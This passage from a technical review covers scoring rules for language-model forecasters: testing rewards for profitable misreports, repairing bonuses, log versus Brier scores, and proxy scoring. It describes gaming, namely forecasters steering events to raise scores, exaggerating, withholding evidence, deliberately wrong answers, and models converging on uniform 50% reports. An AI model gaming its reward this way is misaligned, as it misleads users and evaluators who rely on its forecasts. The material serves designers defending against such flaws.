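These studies report no case of a language model steering events to improve its score. The closest experiment, by Hudson, used small neural networks in an artificial task with eight actions and eight outcomes. When trained on the log score, the networks became more accurate about the actions the simulated decision-maker took but much less accurate about actions overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. When each network instead competed against a copy of itself or a slightly altered version, both kinds of accuracy rose and the decision-maker did better. Training through competition also reduced steering in networks that had already learned it.

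This shows that the incentive can shape a network, but Hudson designed the training so that each update took into account how a change in the forecast would change the decision. Language models trained on past events get no such signal, because their forecasts can't change outcomes that have already happened. Even on unresolved questions, GRPO should remove much of the incentive if it scores all the sampled forecasts against one shared outcome, since an outcome that is easier to predict raises the whole group's average score. That protection would disappear if each forecast produced its own outcome, as it might in a simulation.

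Hudson suggests other ways the behaviour could arise. A model might search for the forecast with the best expected score. Or it might learn from past events to pursue high scores, then infer once in use that its forecasts affect what happens. Developers might also keep the models with the best live records, which would favour any that made their own forecasts come true.

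## How can a designer test and repair a score before using it?

A designer can search for false reports that pay before any forecaster finds them. The search needs only the scoring code:

1. Write one function that takes a report and an outcome and returns the total reward, including every bonus, clip and penalty.
2. Draw several thousand beliefs.
3. For each belief, find the report with the best expected total reward, weighting the outcomes by the belief. On a yes-or-no question, it is enough to try every report in steps of a tenth of a percentage point. With more outcomes, use an optimiser and start it from several places.
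4. Record how far that report is from the belief, and how much extra reward it earns.

Suppose a designer wants decisive forecasts and adds a bonus of 0.2 times the report's distance from 50% to a Brier reward. A forecaster with belief q who reports p then expects

−q(1 − q) − (p − q)² + 0.2 × |p − 0.5|

Above 50%, each extra point of p earns the bonus at a rate of 0.2 and costs 2(p − q), so the two balance at p = q + 0.1. The search finds:

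| Belief | Best report | Expected reward if honest | Expected reward of best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% or 60% | −0.250 | −0.240 |
| 60% | 70% | −0.220 | −0.210 |
| 80% | 90% | −0.100 | −0.090 |
| 95% | 100% | 0.043 | 0.050 |

The designer should calculate expected rewards exactly instead of estimating them from simulated outcomes. At a belief of 60%, a simulation would need about 400 questions before a gain of 0.01 reached twice its standard error.

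The simplest repair is to drop the bonus. A designer who wants to keep it can give a bonus of 0.1 when the report is on the right side of 50% and a penalty of 0.1 when it is on the wrong side. An honest forecaster with a belief of 60% expects 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02, the same as under the original bonus, but now gains nothing by exaggerating. This is the tangent construction again, and it works for any bonus B(p) that is convex in the report p. The proper version is B(p) + B′(p)(o − p), where the outcome o is coded as 1 or 0.

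### Flaws the search can miss

Some flaws affect only extreme beliefs. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of replayable environments for training and testing forecasting agents, computes log loss with a probability floor of 0.1%. As shown earlier, if a grader applies such a floor only to the outcome that happened, the score is improper, but only for beliefs between zero and about 0.27%. A search over whole percentages would miss these beliefs, so the designer should also test extra beliefs close to 0% and 100%.

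Some profitable lies depend on exact ties. Ahmadian studied a penalty for a wrong top choice, under which the profitable lie can be to give every option the same probability. An optimiser moving in small steps will almost never land on that report, so the designer should add such reports to the test by hand, along with 0%, 100% and any threshold in the code.

The search also has to apply the score to the same number of questions that forecasters will face. Under the square-root index of Kučinskas and colleagues, the best report for a belief of 70% is 100% on a single question but about 72% on ten independent questions that all get the same report.

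If a model chooses its answer as well as its confidence, the designer has to search over both. Damani and colleagues prove that a bonus for correctness doesn't change the best confidence for a given answer, because the bonus doesn't depend on the stated confidence. A designer who searched over confidence alone would therefore approve the log reward under which models gave deliberately wrong answers.

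Checking the formula will not reveal problems outside it, such as biased question selection, forecasts that change the outcome, or a training algorithm that rescales the rewards.

### Safe and unsafe combinations

A search can find a flaw but can't prove that none exists. For some combinations of scoring rules, the proof is short. Let S₁(p, q) and S₂(p, q) be the expected scores under two rules for a forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports p, where higher scores are better.

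- **Positive sums of proper rules are proper.** Honesty maximises each expected score, so for positive a and b, aS₁(q, q) + bS₂(q, q) ≥ aS₁(p, q) + bS₂(p, q).
- **A strictly proper rule plus a merely proper one is strictly proper.** For any false report, S₁(q, q) > S₁(p, q) and S₂(q, q) ≥ S₂(p, q). Adding the two gives a strict inequality. Ahmadian calls this step elementary. The harder part is checking that the added term really is proper.
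- **Weights fixed in advance are safe.** If a question has a positive weight w, the expected score is wS(p, q), which has the same best report as S(p, q). The weight can depend on the topic, the date or the market price at the time, but not on the forecaster's report or the outcome.

Most other ways of combining scores need a new proof, and many fail:

| Operation | Example | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|
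| Let the report set the weight | Brier penalty times the report's distance from 50% | always report 50% |
| Keep the best of several scores | count the better of two submitted forecasts | submit 0% and 100% |
| Subtract a proper rule | Brier reward minus the log score | report certainty |
| Bend a score | square root of one question's Brier score | report 0% or 100% |

Weights that depend on the outcome fail too, as shown earlier.

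### Weighting probabilities

Under every strictly proper rule, the honest report has the best expected score, but the rules differ in how heavily they penalize other reports. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and one forecaster says 79% while another says 60%. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) show in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* that the 79% forecast has the better expected Brier score and the 60% forecast has the better expected log score. Du gives an example in which two forecasts of a normally distributed quantity are off by the same factor, one too wide and the other too narrow. The wide forecast does better on the log score, the narrow one does better on the CRPS, and they tie on the spherical score.

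For yes-or-no questions, a weight function w(t) describes these differences. Apart from technical conditions, every proper rule can be written, up to an added amount that depends only on the outcome, as

penalty if the event happens = ∫ₚ¹ (1 − t) w(t) dt

penalty if it does not = ∫₀ᵖ t w(t) dt

Each t stands for a user who acts when the reported probability is above t. This user's loss is 1 − t for failing to act when the event happens and t for acting when it doesn't. The weight w(t) is how much the designer cares about that user. Waghmare and Ziegel trace the representation to a 1989 paper by Schervish.

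A small misreport costs about ½w(q)(p − q)², so the weight at a belief shows how strongly the rule rewards precision there:

| Rule | w(t) | Weight at 1% | At 50% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Log | 1 / (t(1 − t)) | 101 | 4 | 101 |
| Rare-event rule | 1 / t | 100 | 2 | 1 |

The last rule has a penalty of p − ln p − 1 if the event happens and p if it doesn't. It would suit forecasts of earthquakes or bank failures, where the difference between 0.1% and 1% matters more than the difference between 99% and 99.9%. A weight of 1/√t also favours low probabilities but keeps every penalty below 1.4. Both weights keep honest reporting the best strategy because they apply to probabilities, not outcomes. Such a weight can still be a poor choice, as Turtel and colleagues found when they trained a model on a rule that gave low probabilities almost no weight.

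The weight function also simplifies the check for deliberately wrong answers. In the rewards that Tan and colleagues analyse, the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers grows with the stated confidence c at the rate w(c), so a designer needs to check it only at zero confidence, where it is smallest. If a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one there, a forecaster never gains by deliberately answering wrong. The gap at zero confidence is 0 for correctness plus the Brier score, but −1 if the designer doubles the Brier penalty.

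When the outcome is a number, a designer may care most about extreme values, such as a river rising above five metres. Scoring forecasts only when a flood happens would reward forecasters for exaggerating the risk. Allen describes several alternatives. The threshold-weighted CRPS adds up Brier scores for whether the river will exceed each level, with more weight on the levels of interest. The censored likelihood score uses the full log density if there is a flood, and otherwise the log of the probability that there would be none. The conditional likelihood score measures only how well a forecaster predicted the height of a flood, given that one happens, so two forecasters who put the chance of a flood at 1% and 50% can get the same score. Allen warns that some choices of weights make these scores improper, and that focusing on fewer outcomes can make it harder to tell forecasters apart.

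### Near misses and the case for the log score

The log score depends only on the probability a forecast gave to what happened. Du argues that scores should work this way, because other rules can give a better score to a forecast that gave the outcome a lower probability. Suppose the first of three options happens. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.50 for a forecast of (0.50, 0.50, 0) and 0.41 for (0.48, 0.26, 0.26), so the second forecast scores better even though it gave the outcome less probability. A forecast with two separate peaks gets its best CRPS when the outcome falls at the median, even if the median is in a gap to which the forecast gave no probability.

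The argument for counting the probabilities given to outcomes that didn't happen is that some wrong answers are nearly right. If the options are low, medium and high, and the answer is high, a forecast of (0, 0.6, 0.4) was closer than (0.6, 0, 0.4). The log and Brier scores rate them equally. The ranked probability score adds the Brier scores for "above low" and "above medium", which gives 0.36 for the first forecast and 0.72 for the second (lower is better). It is strictly proper because it is a sum of proper rules and the probabilities of those two events determine the whole forecast. Waghmare and Ziegel count this sensitivity to distance as an advantage of the CRPS, which extends the same idea to numbers. The choice of score should depend on whether near misses also benefit users.

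However, distance depends on the scale used to measure it. Du shows that the CRPS can rank one forecast higher when the quantity is a price and another higher when it is the logarithm of the price. The log score ranks the forecasts the same way in both cases.

The dispute between the log and Brier scores is mostly about extreme probabilities. If an event has a 1% chance, the log score penalises a report of 0.1% about as much as a report of 58% on a fair coin, while the Brier score penalises it only as much as a report of 50.9% on that coin. Supporters of the log score think the Brier score is far too lenient, since an insurer who relied on the 0.1% report would charge a tenth of the right price. Du also values the log score's direct meaning in bits, and recommends always including it in an evaluation.

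Supporters of the Brier score answer that a single error in the answer key can ruin a good forecaster's log score. Witkowski and colleagues note that a bounded score is also easier to pay out. They add that the quadratic rule is the only strictly proper one whose expected loss depends only on the difference between the report and the true probability, so a five-point error produces the same expected loss whatever the true probability is.

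Neither side has shown that its rule is better for every purpose, and the training comparisons described earlier found no clear winner. The log score is better when small probabilities matter and the answer key is reliable. The Brier score is safer when answers are noisy or cash payments are involved. Benchmark designers can publish both scores, but they should state in advance which one determines the ranking.

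### When the more accurate forecast is less useful

A better score doesn't always lead to better decisions for the user. Suppose protection against a flood costs 1 and an unprotected flood costs 20. Protection is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood is above 5%, and the true chance is 10%.

| Report | Expected Brier loss from the error | User's decision | User's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
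| 4% | 0.0036 | no protection | 2 |
| 10% (honest and correct) | 0 | protection | 1 |
| 30% | 0.04 | protection | 1 |

The Brier and log scores both rate 4% above 30%, although 30% leads to the better decision. So when every forecaster is imperfect, a general-purpose score can rank a less useful one first. This doesn't justify rewarding exaggeration, because a forecaster that knows the true chance serves the user perfectly well by reporting it, and an exaggerated report would mislead anyone with different costs.

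The designer can repair the score by putting more weight on probabilities near 5%, where this user's decision changes. A rule with all its weight at exactly 5% would measure only the user's losses. It would be proper but not strictly proper, because reports of 10% and 30% would get the same score. Adding a small multiple of the Brier score would make it strictly proper.

### Scoring questions that have not resolved

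Paleka and colleagues call it the gold standard to collect forecasts on open questions and wait for the answers. That can take months or years, and testing on past events risks leaking the answers to the model. Proxy scoring replaces the missing outcome with an estimate of its probability, θ̂, and pays

1 − (p − θ̂)²

Squared error rewards reporting the mean, so the score is strictly proper exactly when the proxy is unbiased, meaning that its average equals the true probability, as Witkowski and colleagues prove. The proxy doesn't have to be right on any particular question. Their proxy extremizes the forecasters' mean m:

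θ̂ = m^α / (m^α + (1 − m)^α)

With α = 2, a mean of 70% becomes 84%. Extremizing makes sense when forecasters have different evidence, because each forecaster's report reflects only part of what the group knows.

A test of the method used 98 questions from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. With 30 questions, the proxy score identified the better of two forecasters an estimated 73% of the time, compared with 82% for the Brier score with real outcomes. With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better than the Brier score, probably because it is less noisy than single outcomes.

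*Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes* (Hege and Kutyniok, 2026) applies the idea to language models, scoring each model against an extremized aggregate of the other models' forecasts. On existing data, these scores correlated strongly with Brier scores, predicted future performance almost as well, and varied much less over time. Simple means and medians could perform poorly as the aggregate, while averaging the models' log odds and then extremizing worked consistently well.

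This is good evidence for using proxy scores to monitor models that aren't rewarded for them. It says little about what would happen if they were, because a rewarded model should predict the aggregate, not the event. Consider a coin that lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with equal chances. Many forecasters each flip it once in private and then forecast a public flip. One who saw heads believes that the next flip has a 68% chance of heads. If all the others report honestly, its best report is:

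| Proxy | Proxy's value if the coin favours heads | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the others | 61% | 56% |
| Extremized, α = 2 | 71% | 62% |
| Extremized, α = 3.16 | 80% | 68% |

Only the last proxy is unbiased, and the designer can't choose the right α without knowing how much evidence the forecasters share. With the other two, the forecaster does best to leave part of what it learned out of its report. The distortion can get worse if the other forecasters also respond to the reward. If every model reports 50% on every question, the aggregate is 50% and they all get a perfect score. Witkowski and colleagues acknowledge such dishonest equilibria and say the evidence on whether they arise in practice is mixed.

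Models' forecasts may also be similar for less strategic reasons. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed ForecastBench's market questions, where many forecasters see a market price before answering. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Of 531 sets of forecasts, 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price. Dominus cautions that this doesn't prove copying. But an aggregate of such forecasts would largely reproduce the market price, and a model whose forecast corrected an error in that price would lose points when scored against the aggregate. Dominus recommends publishing the score that copying the price would earn, which was 70.9 on ForecastBench's index in August 2026. Benchmarks that use proxy scores could also publish the score that copying the aggregate would earn.

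Mixing proxy scores with real ones reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. If the reward is the Brier score plus λ times the proxy score, a forecaster with belief q who expects a proxy of m does best to report

(q + λm) / (1 + λ)

With equal weights, a model that believes 95% and expects a proxy of 69% should report 82%.

Another instant measure checks whether forecasts are consistent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* uses the example of a model that gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election. A trader could sell the model a $1 bet on each party for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. Consistency scores based on such trades also correlated strongly with later Brier scores. They would fail as a reward, because forecasts can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. Both measures are best used only for provisional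 rankings, with prizes and training rewards held back until the questions resolve.
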